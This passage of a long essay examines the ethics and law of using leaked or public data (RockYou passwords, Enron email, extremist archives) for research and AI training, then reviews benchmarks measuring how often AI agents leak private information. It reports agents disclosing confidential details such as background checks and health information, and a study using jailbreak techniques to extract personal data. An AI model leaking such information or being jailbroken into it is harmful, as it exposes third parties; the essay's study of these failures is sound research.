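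Only 12 of the 28 papers that Thomas and colleagues reviewed had a section on ethics, and 24 didn't mention an ethics board, the committee that reviews research involving people. Of the other four, two reported exemptions, and two had approval only because they also included surveys or other direct research on people. Thomas and colleagues had chosen papers that discussed ethics, so the wider field was probably worse. None of the works they considered had obtained consent from the people in the data.

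Thomas and colleagues also assessed the five arguments that researchers gave most often.

| Argument for using the data | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Earlier published studies used it | Poor. Those studies may have been unethical, and a new use needs its own justification |
| It is already public | Not enough. New techniques can identify people in public data |
| The harm has already happened | Acceptable only if researchers identify nobody, and they may need to store the data securely |
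| Attackers already use it | May be acceptable if the research prevents harm without causing more |
| The research is impossible without it | May be acceptable if the benefit is large enough and there is no further harm |

Nine years later, Anand and colleagues still relied partly on the first two arguments when they called their datasets public and widely studied. Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026), in *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable*, also reject the idea that public availability settles the ethical question. They argue that ethical thinking should start there, and that researchers should draw no more attention to exposed information than they need to.

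In *Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?* (2021), Ienca and Vayena argue that researchers who had no part in a hack may be able to use the published files lawfully, but that research integrity requires more than legality. The Register (2021) reports that they compare the problem with older debates about data from Nazi medical experiments. They set out six considerations: the balance of risk and benefit, whether the data is unique, whether its origin is traceable, consent, privacy, and approval by an ethics board.

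Waldek and colleagues used these criteria to plan their study of far-right extremists, and their university's ethics board approved it. The researchers had no realistic way to ask for consent. Many users wrote under false names, and the researchers believed that identifying them would breach Australian privacy law. Contacting people who had left the movement could have distressed them or drawn them back in. It could also have led current members to harass the researchers.

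They add that extremists would be unlikely to agree to research that harms their cause. Expecting people to refuse is normally a reason not to study them, so this argument works only if preventing violence is important enough to override a refusal. It probably is for Iron March, which was the main organising platform for a violent neo-fascist network. The argument is weaker for Gab, a general social network, because many of its users never planned any violence and the archive includes their private posts.

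The uniqueness test can also count against privacy, since writing that people didn't expect outsiders to read can be hard to replace. Waldek and colleagues consider Iron March irreplaceable partly because its members wrote with little fear that academics or police were watching. They value the Gab archive partly for its private posts, which let them compare what people write in public and in private.

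Researchers sometimes decide that they don't need stolen data. Poor and Davidson were studying Patreon, a website where fans pay artists and other creators, when hackers published its entire database. They had already been collecting public pages from the site, and concluded that "we want this data but we don't need it". *Analyzing the Ethical Implications of Research Using Leaked Data* contrasts their decision with a political scientist's argument that colleagues should use leaked documents because they offer insights unavailable elsewhere. The two positions are compatible, because public pages could answer most of the questions about Patreon, but a secret diplomatic cable may have no public equivalent.

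### Testing the password research

Researchers have almost no source of real passwords other than leaks. They can ask volunteers to make up passwords, but people may choose differently when no real account is at stake. A well-run website can't supply real ones because it stores them in a scrambled form that even its staff can't read. Readable lists therefore come mainly from sites with poor security, like RockYou, which the FTC faulted for failing to use protections such as encryption.

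This research could plausibly benefit the public, too. In *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, Zou, An and Wang call guessing attacks the most effective way to evaluate how strong passwords are. A website could use a model like PassGPT+ to warn someone that a new password is weak, even if it contains a capital letter and a number. But Anand and colleagues measured only how many passwords their model guessed. They didn't build a strength meter or test whether one would lead people to choose better passwords.

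Whether research on stolen data adds harm depends on how researchers use the data. Thomas and colleagues compare two websites that both held leaked passwords. LeakedSource helped attackers by selling access to the passwords, and police arrested its operators. Have I Been Pwned helps victims by letting them check whether a leak included their details, and it never shows anyone a password.

Training PassGPT+ is unlikely to do much further harm to RockYou's users. Passwords can contain personal details, such as the name and birth year of Martin's daughter, but the researchers used lists that didn't link passwords to users' names or email addresses. They should still have addressed the inclusion of children's passwords. RockYou had to delete its young users' information in 2012, but researchers may still be training models on some of those users' passwords in 2026. They can't identify and remove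 these passwords because the list doesn't include ages.

Standards for sharing stolen data also seem to have become less strict. In 2009, Weir and colleagues treated their password lists as confidential, although the lists were already public, and offered them only to researchers who accepted ethical rules. Anand and colleagues direct readers to public copies on Kaggle and GitHub, which makes the experiment easier to repeat but also sends more people to the stolen data.

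The paper does worst on independent review, because it doesn't report any. An ethics board might have exempted the project on the grounds that it didn't involve human subjects, a test Thomas and colleagues criticise as too narrow. A useful review would have asked about the children's passwords and the danger of releasing the code. The password research is still easier to defend than most uses of stolen data. The best arguments for it are that the stolen data has no good substitute and that the research is valuable to defenders. Anand and colleagues explain the value to defenders well but hardly mention the lack of a substitute.

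### Rewarding theft

Some scholars worry that using stolen data encourages people to steal more of it. Poor and Davidson feared that using the Patreon files might legitimise crime, and Thomas and colleagues list encouraging future leaks among the possible harms of such research. The worry seems weak for RockYou, since academics didn't pay the hackers and the hackers probably weren't hoping to help academics. It is stronger when activists hack an extremist site to expose its members, because a published study gives the activists some of the attention they wanted.

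The worry is more serious now that AI developers pay for workplace messages, because a thief could try to sell stolen ones through a broker as the records of a failed startup. The buyer would be paying for a theft without knowing it. Ienca and Vayena's traceability test would help if developers applied it to purchases and demanded proof of who had owned the messages and how the seller got them.

The usual defence of using stolen data is that attackers already have it, and defenders need to see what attackers see. In 2012, Kelley and colleagues argued that attackers could use leaked passwords to improve their guesses, so the people who run websites should be able to learn from the same lists. This is a good reason to study the leaked RockYou passwords, but a weaker reason to publish a better guessing program, because attackers may not have that program yet, and a licence limiting it to defensive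 research won't stop them from using it.

The reply also doesn't apply to ordinary AI products. A password-strength meter trained on stolen passwords can protect people from someone who has the same list. But if a thief has Martin's email about Joan's illness, training an office assistant on another copy doesn't protect her.

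## What the law requires of those who release, copy and train

Under US law, hardly anyone who handled Martin's email would need permission from him or Joan. The agency would have to follow rules on public records, the freight company would have to follow rules on its own mail system, and the AI developer would mainly have to follow copyright law. European law protects Joan more because it covers information about her regardless of who wrote it. But even in Europe, AI developers seldom rely on consent.

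### The agency

Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 6 lets the agency withhold personnel, medical and similar files if releasing them would be a "clearly unwarranted invasion of personal privacy". In Department of the Air Force v. Rose (1976), the Supreme Court read this as requiring a balance between a person's privacy and the public's interest in seeing how the government works. It added in Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee (1989) that the public interest has to concern what the government is doing. The public would learn nothing about the agency from Joan's MS, so if a newspaper requested the freight company's mail, staff would have a strong case for blacking out the sentence about it, and they wouldn't have to ask Joan.

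They wouldn't have to black it out either, because the exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but don't require it to. FERC made this point about trade secrets when it published the Enron files, and took the same view of employees' private conversations.

The Privacy Act of 1974 comes closer to a consent rule. It generally forbids agencies to disclose a record about someone without that person's written consent, with many exceptions. But it covers only records that the agency retrieves by the person's name or another identifier, such as a number. If an agency looked up Joan's diagnosis at all, it would probably do so under Martin's name, so the Act is unlikely to help her.

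### The freight company

US employers have wide freedom to read work email. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 makes it a crime to break into stored messages, but it exempts whoever provides the mail service, which at work is usually the employer. In Smyth v. Pillsbury (1996), a federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed the case of an employee fired over emails to his supervisor. He said the company had repeatedly assured staff that their email would stay confidential and wouldn't be used against them, but the court ruled that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in messages sent over the company's system.

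That was a harsh decision by a single trial court. Some states, including New York, require employers to tell staff about monitoring, but notifying Martin is different from asking for his consent.

Joan has no obvious claim against the company. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors, not colleagues who mention an illness in an email. Most states let people sue those who publicize private facts about them, if the publicity is highly offensive and the facts are of no legitimate public concern. Publishing Joan's diagnosis might qualify, but the publisher here is a federal agency, which is hard to sue for damages.

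People who repeat an official release have a strong defence. In The Florida Star v. B.J.F. (1989), a sheriff's department had mistakenly included a rape victim's name in a report it put in its press room, and a newspaper printed the name. The Supreme Court threw out the damages she had won from the newspaper, because it had lawfully obtained truthful information about a matter of public significance. The Court said it was not protecting every true publication, and Joan could argue that her illness has no public significance. But the case shows that a victim may recover little once an official has mistakenly released the information.

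### Stolen messages

The First Amendment can also protect someone who publishes material that another person obtained illegally. In Bartnicki v. Vopper (2001), an unknown person secretly recorded a phone call between two teachers' union negotiators, and a radio host played the tape on air. The Supreme Court ruled six to three for the host because he had taken no part in the recording, he had obtained the tape lawfully, and the call concerned a public labour dispute.

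The ruling is narrower than people sometimes suggest. The Court left open whether the law could punish the disclosure of trade secrets or "domestic gossip or other information of purely private concern", a description that fits Joan's illness. Two of the six judges in the majority also wrote separately to stress the unusual facts, including a taped remark about blowing up porches.

A journalist who publishes stolen emails about a fraud can rely on Bartnicki with some confidence. The case gives much weaker support to an AI developer, who would be using the emails for their grammar and office routine rather than to inform the public. A developer who paid the thief or asked for the theft would be in an even worse position.

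### Copyright in a released email

Copyright law requires permission by default, but it must come from the copyright owner, which is the freight company for Martin's email and Carol's employer for her reply.

The agency's release doesn't change this. Federal law denies copyright to works that government employees write as part of their jobs, but not to works that private companies hand over to the government. The Enron emails are therefore public record but not automatically in the public domain.

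In practice the owner has little reason to sue. A US company has to register a work before it can bring an infringement case, and hardly any company registers its email. Copyright also protects wording, not facts, so the freight company could object to a copy of Martin's three sentences but not to someone writing in their own words that Joan has MS.

If an owner did sue, the developer would argue fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took and the effect on its market. Two federal judges in California applied this test to language models in June 2025, in lawsuits by authors over their books.

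| | Bartz v. Anthropic | Kadrey v. Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | William Alsup | Vince Chhabria |
| Training on books | Fair use, and "exceedingly transformative" | Fair use here, because the authors had too little evidence of market harm |
| Wider view of training | Comparable to teaching people to write | Often illegal, because models could flood the market with competing books |
| Copies from pirate libraries | Keeping them in a permanent library was not fair use | Downloading them for training shared in the purpose of the training |

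The judges disagreed most sharply about pirated copies, the issue closest to a stolen archive. Alsup doubted that a company could justify taking books from a pirate site when it could have bought them. That reasoning doesn't fully apply to company mailboxes, which usually aren't for sale. A developer could argue that the lack of a lawful source makes the copying easier to defend, though that would be an odd result.

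Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Anthropic paid for how it had acquired the books, since Judge Alsup had already ruled that training on them was fair use. The settlement covered only books registered with the Copyright Office in time, so a similar deal would exclude nearly all company emails.

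In September 2026, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled that ROSS Intelligence had not made fair use of Westlaw's case summaries when it trained a competing legal search tool on them. The court distinguished this use from generative AI. A model trained on Martin's email doesn't compete with the email, which would help the developer. The developer's main difficulty would be that the company never chose to publish the email, and courts give unpublished work more protection.

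The freight company might reply that it could have sold its mail as training data. Both California judges refused to count lost fees for training licences as market harm, because that would assume the developer needed a licence. If other courts agree, the growing trade in company messages won't make copyright claims over leaked ones much stronger.

### Protective orders

Discovery doesn't require the consent of the people who wrote the documents or appear in them, but courts limit how the side that receives the documents may use them. Under the federal rules, a judge who finds good cause can issue a protective order to protect a party or anyone else from embarrassment or undue burden.

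The parties usually draft the protective order themselves. It lets them mark documents as confidential, or as "attorneys' eyes only" if even the opposing company's staff shouldn't see them. It forbids any use outside the case and requires the recipients to return or destroy the documents when the case ends. Training a commercial model on them would clearly breach the order. The Supreme Court upheld such limits in Seattle Times v. Rhinehart (1984), even though the recipient was a newspaper that wanted to publish what it learned.

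The protection weakens when someone files a document with the court, because the public has a right to see what judges rely on. In New York's federal courts, the presumption of access is particularly strong for papers that support a request for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Lawyers can ask the judge to seal a filing but must justify the request. Federal rules require them to shorten Social Security and account numbers and to remove full birth dates, children's names and, in criminal cases, home addresses. The rules don't cover diagnoses, so if Martin's email became an exhibit, somebody would have to notice the sentence about Joan and ask to redact it.

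A settlement can also make documents public, as the tobacco agreement did. An agency can set aside its own protective orders. When FERC released the Enron files, it changed or overrode any conflicting orders in at least 18 of its proceedings. It also published companies' confidential legal advice, reasoning that they had given up the right to keep it secret by handing it over. Companies that objected had five days to go to court before the release.

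### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI shows these limits working on a large scale. The Times and other news publishers wanted to find out how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and in November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give them 20 million conversations. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), OpenAI had drawn these at random from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, excluding those of its business, education and developer customers.

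OpenAI offered to search the conversations and hand over only those involving the publishers' work. Wang refused the offer, and in January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision and rejected OpenAI's privacy objection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Wang had relied on two safeguards: OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order already covered the case. Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* also describes an "attorneys' eyes only" restriction.

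Nobody asked the users for consent, and their consent was not part of the test. Stein wrote that Wang had "adequately balanced" their privacy against the relevance of the conversations. The people the users had written about were even further removed from the decision. If Carol had pasted Martin's email into ChatGPT to draft a reply, removing the names would still leave the account of Joan's illness.

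OpenAI's proposal would have exposed fewer conversations to outsiders, but the publishers would have had to trust their opponent's search. With the full sample, their experts could run their own. In its October 2026 brief, OpenAI says its own expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI also says that the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates. So far, the public has learned a statistic about the conversations, not what people wrote in them, so the users have fared far better than the Enron employees did.

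In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to block copied text, along with parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers have also asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversations, as Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports. Users who want their old chats deleted are not parties to the case, though their interests conflict with those of litigants who want evidence preserved.

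OpenAI's internal messages have had less protection than its users' chats. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes filings made public in September, in which the head of ChatGPT wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat". Discovery material usually becomes public through court filings like these, and disclosure seems justified here because a senior manager was discussing the issue in dispute. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers, who say that OpenAI used 10.8 million of their works, were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling in early November.

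### Public data in Europe

Suppose instead that Martin, Joan and the developer are all in the European Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person, with no general exception for information that is already public. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which the board put out for comment in July, apply this to AI training and treat collecting and storing personal data from public websites as regulated activities.

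California's privacy law, by contrast, excludes information that is lawfully available from government records. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that exemptions of this kind are too generous to AI developers. They examined a collection of 12.8 billion captioned web images and estimated that at least 136,000 show people's résumés. They also report that someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier collection. One of its creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, because the dataset contained only links. Joan could expect similar answers from everyone who had passed on a copy of Martin's email.

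A developer in Europe needs a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is one of six, and the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that none ranks above the others. Private companies training AI models usually rely on legitimate interests, which has three conditions. The developer must have a lawful and specific interest, such as building an office assistant. It must need the personal data to pursue that interest. The interests of the people the data is about must not outweigh the developer's.

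Using Martin's email would be hard to justify under the second condition. The same opinion suggests replacing real names and email addresses with fake ones, particularly when the real details don't matter to the training. A message about an invented colleague can still teach a model how people explain an absence.

The third condition depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. The EDPB tells regulators to consider whether the data was public, whether the person had any relationship with the developer, and whether they knew the data was online. Joan did not publish her diagnosis, has never dealt with the developer and may not know that the email exists, so her case against the developer is strong on all three points. The developer could much more easily justify using an executive's public statement about the company's prices.

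### Health data, notice and objection

Joan's diagnosis has extra protection because it is health data. The GDPR forbids its use unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of them. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The EDPB notes that the EU's highest court requires a clear, deliberate act by the person concerned, so Martin writing the email wouldn't count, and neither would an agency publishing it. Another exception covers scientific research if EU or national law provides for it with safeguards, so a university might be able to use the diagnosis lawfully when a chatbot company can't.

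The court has also ruled that if someone collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when collecting them, a single sensitive item can make it unlawful to use the whole set. Joan's one sentence could therefore make it unlawful to use an archive of a million messages. Applied literally, the rule would forbid most large collections of office mail or web text.

The developer would normally have to tell the people in the archive that it had their data. The GDPR excuses developers from this if it is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and developers of large models are likely to claim that exception. Their claim is less convincing for email archives than for most web pages, because an email archive contains people's email addresses. Many of the addresses will have stopped working, and Joan's might not be there, but a developer could at least try the others.

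She could also object to the use and ask for deletion. To object, she would have to point to her particular situation, which her illness makes easy. The developer would then have to stop unless it had compelling grounds to continue. Both rights are stronger than anything Enron's employees had in 2003, but she won't use either if she doesn't know that Martin's email exists.

Martin's consent would be a weak basis for all of this, since European regulators presume that staff can't freely refuse an employer. European law therefore protects workers mostly by limiting what employers may do. In Bărbulescu v. Romania (2017), an employer had read a man's private messages on a work account and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, held that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". An employee in Smyth's position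 would have had a much better chance in that court.

### When the training itself was unlawful

If a developer trains on personal data without a valid legal basis, regulators can fine it, order it to delete part or all of the dataset, or order it to delete the model. The EDPB requires any such order to be proportionate, taking into account the risk to people, the volume of data and whether retraining would solve the problem. One email about Joan would hardly justify deleting a large model, but it could justify removing the email and preventing the model from revealing her diagnosis.

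What happens next depends on whether the model still contains personal data. The opinion treats a model as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data from it is insignificant, whether through a deliberate attack or an ordinary question. The models trained on the Pile that produced more than a thousand real Enron addresses would probably not count as anonymous, but a larger model trained on deduplicated text might.

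If the model isn't anonymous, the original illegality can affect later use, including by other companies. A business that adopts someone else's model should check where the training data came from, and the EDPB gives the example of checking whether any came from a security breach. Such checks would help limit a market in stolen messages if businesses could see what their suppliers had trained on.

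If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't cover its operation, and the unlawful training shouldn't affect it. This is reasonable, because a model that reveals nothing about Joan can't expose her. But it also lets a developer train on data it had no right to use, keep the skills the model learned, and face only whatever penalty a regulator imposes for the training. The opinion is guidance to regulators, who still have to decide each case, and national law can be stricter. Italy, for example, bans the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

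### The proposed EU amendment

EU lawmakers are considering changes that would make much of this easier for developers. The European Commission proposed them in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Member states opposed its clause on AI training in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But by 21 October they had agreed on a negotiating position that includes a version of the clause.

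Their new Article 88bis would state explicitly that developers can rely on legitimate interests to build and run AI. Sensitive data could remain in training sets only if nobody had collected it on purpose, KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains. A company that found such data would have to delete it. If deletion was technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

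For Joan, this would replace a ban that few developers can obey with a duty to clean up. That is more realistic, but because the duty begins when a company finds something, it gives companies a reason not to look. It is also unclear whether health details in an office archive would count as incidental if the developer knew from published audits that such archives contain them.

The privacy campaign group noyb calls the change a "digital expropriation". In noyb's *AI* (2026), it argues that AI companies' profits would generally override people's rights, and that the companies would not need to ask for consent. It is right about consent, but that describes current practice too. The claim about profits seems overstated, because KIberblick reads the text as keeping the balancing test. The group is more convincing when it says that the safeguards the member states added, such as the right to object,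 would have applied anyway. In EDPB and EDPS's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EU's data protection authorities had called a special AI clause unnecessary, though they supported a narrow exception for leftover sensitive data.

Another change could matter more to the trade in company messages. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the member states kept the GDPR's definition of personal data but added that data with names replaced by labels would not be personal for a recipient who can't identify the people behind them. A buyer of the freight company's mail might then argue that the GDPR didn't cover the message about Person 3's MS. The argument would fail if the buyer could identify her from her other messages, but Joan would have trouble finding out whether it could.

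None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow.

### Telling the public what is in a training set

Several of these rights depend on knowing what a developer trained on. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones.

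The template is unlikely to reveal a small archive. Developers have to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public datasets they used for that type of content, such as text. The Enron emails were 0.14% of the Pile. A developer who used the whole Pile might name it, and a knowledgeable reader could then work out that the emails were included. But a developer who added the emails separately could cover them with a general description. Developers can also describe privately obtained data in general terms, so a company that bought a failed startup's messages wouldn't normally have to name the startup.

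Small projects can fall outside the duty. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies an existing model takes on these obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. OpenPipe's training run on Enron mailboxes cost about $80, and the chatbot that imitates Epstein runs on a home computer. Neither is likely to have come near the threshold.

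California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, goes further in some respects. It covers fine-tuning as well as pre-training. Developers have to state the sources or owners of their datasets, whether they bought or licensed the data, and whether it contains personal information. But the law requires only a "high-level summary", which a developer could satisfy with a phrase such as "publicly available business correspondence".

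The bill's question about personal information relies on the definition in California's privacy law, which excludes information lawfully available from government records. A developer who trained on emails published by a federal agency could therefore argue that the emails contain no personal information, even though they include Joan's name and diagnosis.

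## Whether these archives shape how models treat private information

AI agents can now read a person's mail and answer it. Suppose Carol asks one to tell another supplier who will be on Thursday's call. The agent finds Martin's email and writes that Joan is at home with a flare-up of her MS. It copied her diagnosis from the mailbox, so the leak doesn't depend on the model having memorised anything in training. But training on archives like Enron's could affect how the model chooses what to pass on.

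Using these archives could shape how models treat private information. A model might imitate how people in an archive share information. Fine-tuning might lead it to treat anything it can read as fit to repeat. Developers might adjust a model to score well on tests that measure privacy by whether it withholds an email address, and so neglect cases like Joan's.

### What a model can learn from the emails

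Pre-training uses only the text of an email. Martin's email would change the model's weights in the same way whether everyone involved had donated it or someone had stolen it. A lack of consent therefore can't by itself teach a model to ignore consent, even if it is objectionable for other reasons. The model could learn that consent was missing only from text, for instance if the dataset's creator had added a line above each email saying that a regulator had published it without asking the writers.

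A model can learn from these archives how office workers share information. Martin's email could teach it either to disclose private information or to protect it, because he tells a customer about a colleague's illness and then asks her to keep it to herself. Archives also underrepresent discretion, since they record what people disclosed but not what they chose to withhold. If nine of Martin's colleagues told their customers only that Joan was away, their emails would look like ordinary scheduling, with no sign that the writers had left something out.

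It's unclear how much any of this affects a finished model. The Enron emails were a tiny part of the Pile, and developers usually train a model further before releasing it, partly to change how it behaves. But the Pile included hardly any other email, so a model trained on it may have learned about office email in large part from Enron.

### Testing what agents share

Researchers can test a model's conduct without knowing what it was trained on. *ConfAIde* (2023) tested whether models could work out which information was appropriate to share when nobody was trying to trick them. *PrivacyLens* (2024) turned cases like these into 493 short stories in which an agent has looked through someone's files and has to write a message. In one, a therapist asks his agent to email a psychologist friend about treatment methods. His notes on the methods are next to notes on a session with a patient, and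 a good email leaves the patient out. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Privacy in Action* that leading models leaked private information in over a quarter of cases, even with a reminder about privacy.

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It answered correctly 98% of the time when they asked whether the information was sensitive, but leaked sensitive information in 33% of cases when it had to write the message. Its written reasoning rarely mentioned privacy and was mostly about finishing the task.

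They then required the model, before it wrote anything, to list each piece of information it might share, with the five parameters of contextual integrity, and decide whether each flow was appropriate. GPT-4o's leak rate fell to 8%, and its helpfulness score fell slightly, from 2.69 to 2.45 out of 3. DeepSeek-R1 still leaked in 36 cases. In 18 of them it had wrongly judged the information acceptable to share, and in 11 it had correctly judged it unacceptable but leaked it anyway.

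Scripted stories probably understate how often models leak confidential information. When Wang and colleagues connected OpenAI's o3 to working Gmail and Notion accounts, it leaked in 26% of cases, compared with 17% in the scripted version. Some of its searches failed, so it sometimes found the confidential document but not the public one it needed.

*Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests* (Cai, Huang and Hou, October 2026) used 149 email tasks from *Privacy in Action*, containing 480 sensitive items. The agent ran on a DeepSeek model, and a checker returned unsuitable drafts for repair. The paper compared this with a system in which a small local model first rewrote each draft, using a list of what to keep and what to make vaguer. It also tested versions of the requests that pressed for exact figures or original records.

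| System | Ordinary requests that led to a leak | Pressing requests that led to a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Checker only | 17 of 149 (11.4%) | 42 of 149 (28.2%) |
| Local rewriting, then checker | 6 of 149 (4.0%) | 28 of 149 (18.8%) |

Both systems include a checker, so even the higher rates come from an agent with some protection. The same DeepSeek model also checked the drafts and, under different instructions, judged the leaks, so it may have missed the same problem twice.

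The result for requests that press for details is more worrying. A customer who asks for "all the relevant details" about a missed call may not be asking about anyone's health, but an agent could answer as if they were.

### Newer agents

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 936 tasks involving invented people and eleven applications, such as Gmail, Slack and a calendar. In one task, a recruiter asks an agent to update a hiring manager about a candidate, and the agent includes a sensitive background-check record. Every task could be completed without the protected information. The researchers ran each task five times on twelve combinations of a model and the software that operates it. Seven of them follow.

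| Model and software | Tasks completed | Leaked on the first run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
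| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see. Guo and colleagues wrote instructions that made leaks more likely, for example by asking for a message that a reader could understand on its own, and kept only tasks on which a trial agent had leaked. The comparisons between agents are more useful. Claude Opus 5 leaked 11 percentage points more often in OpenClaw than in Claude Code with the same training, so training alone can't explain what an agent shares.

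The agents were better at protecting information with an obvious label or format. On average they leaked 17% of the credit card details they were supposed to protect and 29% of the social security numbers, but 77% of the booking details and 85% of the personal preferences. They were also fairly careful with medical information, so they might protect Joan's medical details better than a remark that she will be at home until March.

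In June, *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) found similar differences among 15 agents. On average the agents leaked in 68% of 117 scenarios, which were again deliberately difficult. In one, the user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send a contact the remaining items on a to-do list as a status update. It sent all twelve, including errands to the vet and the dry-cleaner. Opus 4.7 still had the lowest leak rate of the 15, at 14%. Gemini 3.1 Pro included the necessary information most often, in 97% of scenarios, and also leaked most often, in 98%.

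Goel and Gurevych then told three models to name the recipient, and the norms for sharing with that recipient, before writing. Leaks fell from 52% to 16% of attempted tasks, and the share of messages with all the necessary information rose from 63% to 86%. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) reports that planning around who will receive a message and what they could infer from it cut privacy failures by 53% to 80%, but also reduced usefulness.

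If a short instruction prevents most leaks, the models must already have learned much of the relevant norm. This is evidence that office archives and other training data have not left them unable to recognise confidential information. The archives could still affect whether a model applies the norm without being instructed to.

### Fine-tuning that makes disclosure normal

*Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that harmless-looking training can change how models treat private information. The researchers used a model to write 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two equally useful answers. In one answer, the assistant asked permission before using the user's emails or files, while in the other it used whatever was relevant without asking. Using them without asking was appropriate for a personal assistant, and none of the answers broke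 a confidence.

They fine-tuned copies of six models on each version and tested them on *PrivacyLens*. Training on the cautious answers barely changed accuracy. Training on the other set lowered it by an average of 70% relative to the original score. A drop of that size would take a model from 90 correct cases in 100 to about 27.

Goel, Emde and colleagues found smaller drops with existing datasets. Training on conversations about emotional experiences lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 24%, customer-support chats by 17%, and code that printed a program's internal values by 20%. School maths problems had almost no effect. After training on the emotional and customer-support conversations, models scored about as well as before on tests of general safety and common sense, so a developer who ran only those tests would not notice the damage.

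None of the datasets was an email archive, and it's hard to guess whether training on one would make a model handle private information better or worse. Goel, Emde and colleagues found that the most damaging examples were long first-person accounts of feelings and experiences. Brief, businesslike exchanges had the opposite effect, even when they contained personal facts. Most office email is businesslike, so training on it might do no harm, or might even help.

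The way a developer uses an archive may matter more than what is in it. OpenPipe rewarded its Enron assistant for finding facts in a mailbox and reporting them. This was appropriate because the imagined user was always the mailbox's owner, but the training answers that made models worse at protecting privacy in *Privacy Collapse* were appropriate too. *Privacy Collapse* tested only fine-tuning in which a model learns to copy example answers, whereas OpenPipe used reinforcement learning. Someone should run *PrivacyLens* on the Enron assistant before and after its training, which would be inexpensive.

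### When privacy means withholding an address

Tests that use the Enron emails mostly measure something narrower than good judgement about sharing. Li and colleagues, for example, counted how many of 100 email addresses a model would produce. This is a reasonable measure of memorisation, but a poor target for a developer who wants a discreet assistant. Carol's agent should be able to give a colleague Martin's work address, which exists so that people can write to him. A model that refused to give out such addresses would score well, but could still tell another supplier about Joan.

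Refusals aren't a reliable sign that a model is protecting addresses. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on unrelated factual questions. The share of 200 Enron addresses it could produce rose from 16% to 37%, while its refusal rate stayed the same.

Automated judges make the scores even less reliable. In *PrivacyEvalClaw*, Nakka, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked about 70 kinds of personal information for 50 people from the Enron emails, using 55 known techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. They gave the 125,000 responses to a range of automated judges, which often disagreed about whether a response was a leak, for example when it told a fictional story about the person or suggested where to look for the information. On a smaller set that people had also labelled, a majority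 vote of twelve specialised safety filters agreed with the human labels only 51% of the time, while the best single language-model judge agreed 80% of the time.

Nakka and colleagues believe that the details they asked about were not in the Enron emails, so a model that supplied one would have invented it or learned it elsewhere. Either way, the test put real people's names next to sensitive claims about them, and fictional names would have worked just as well for comparing judges.

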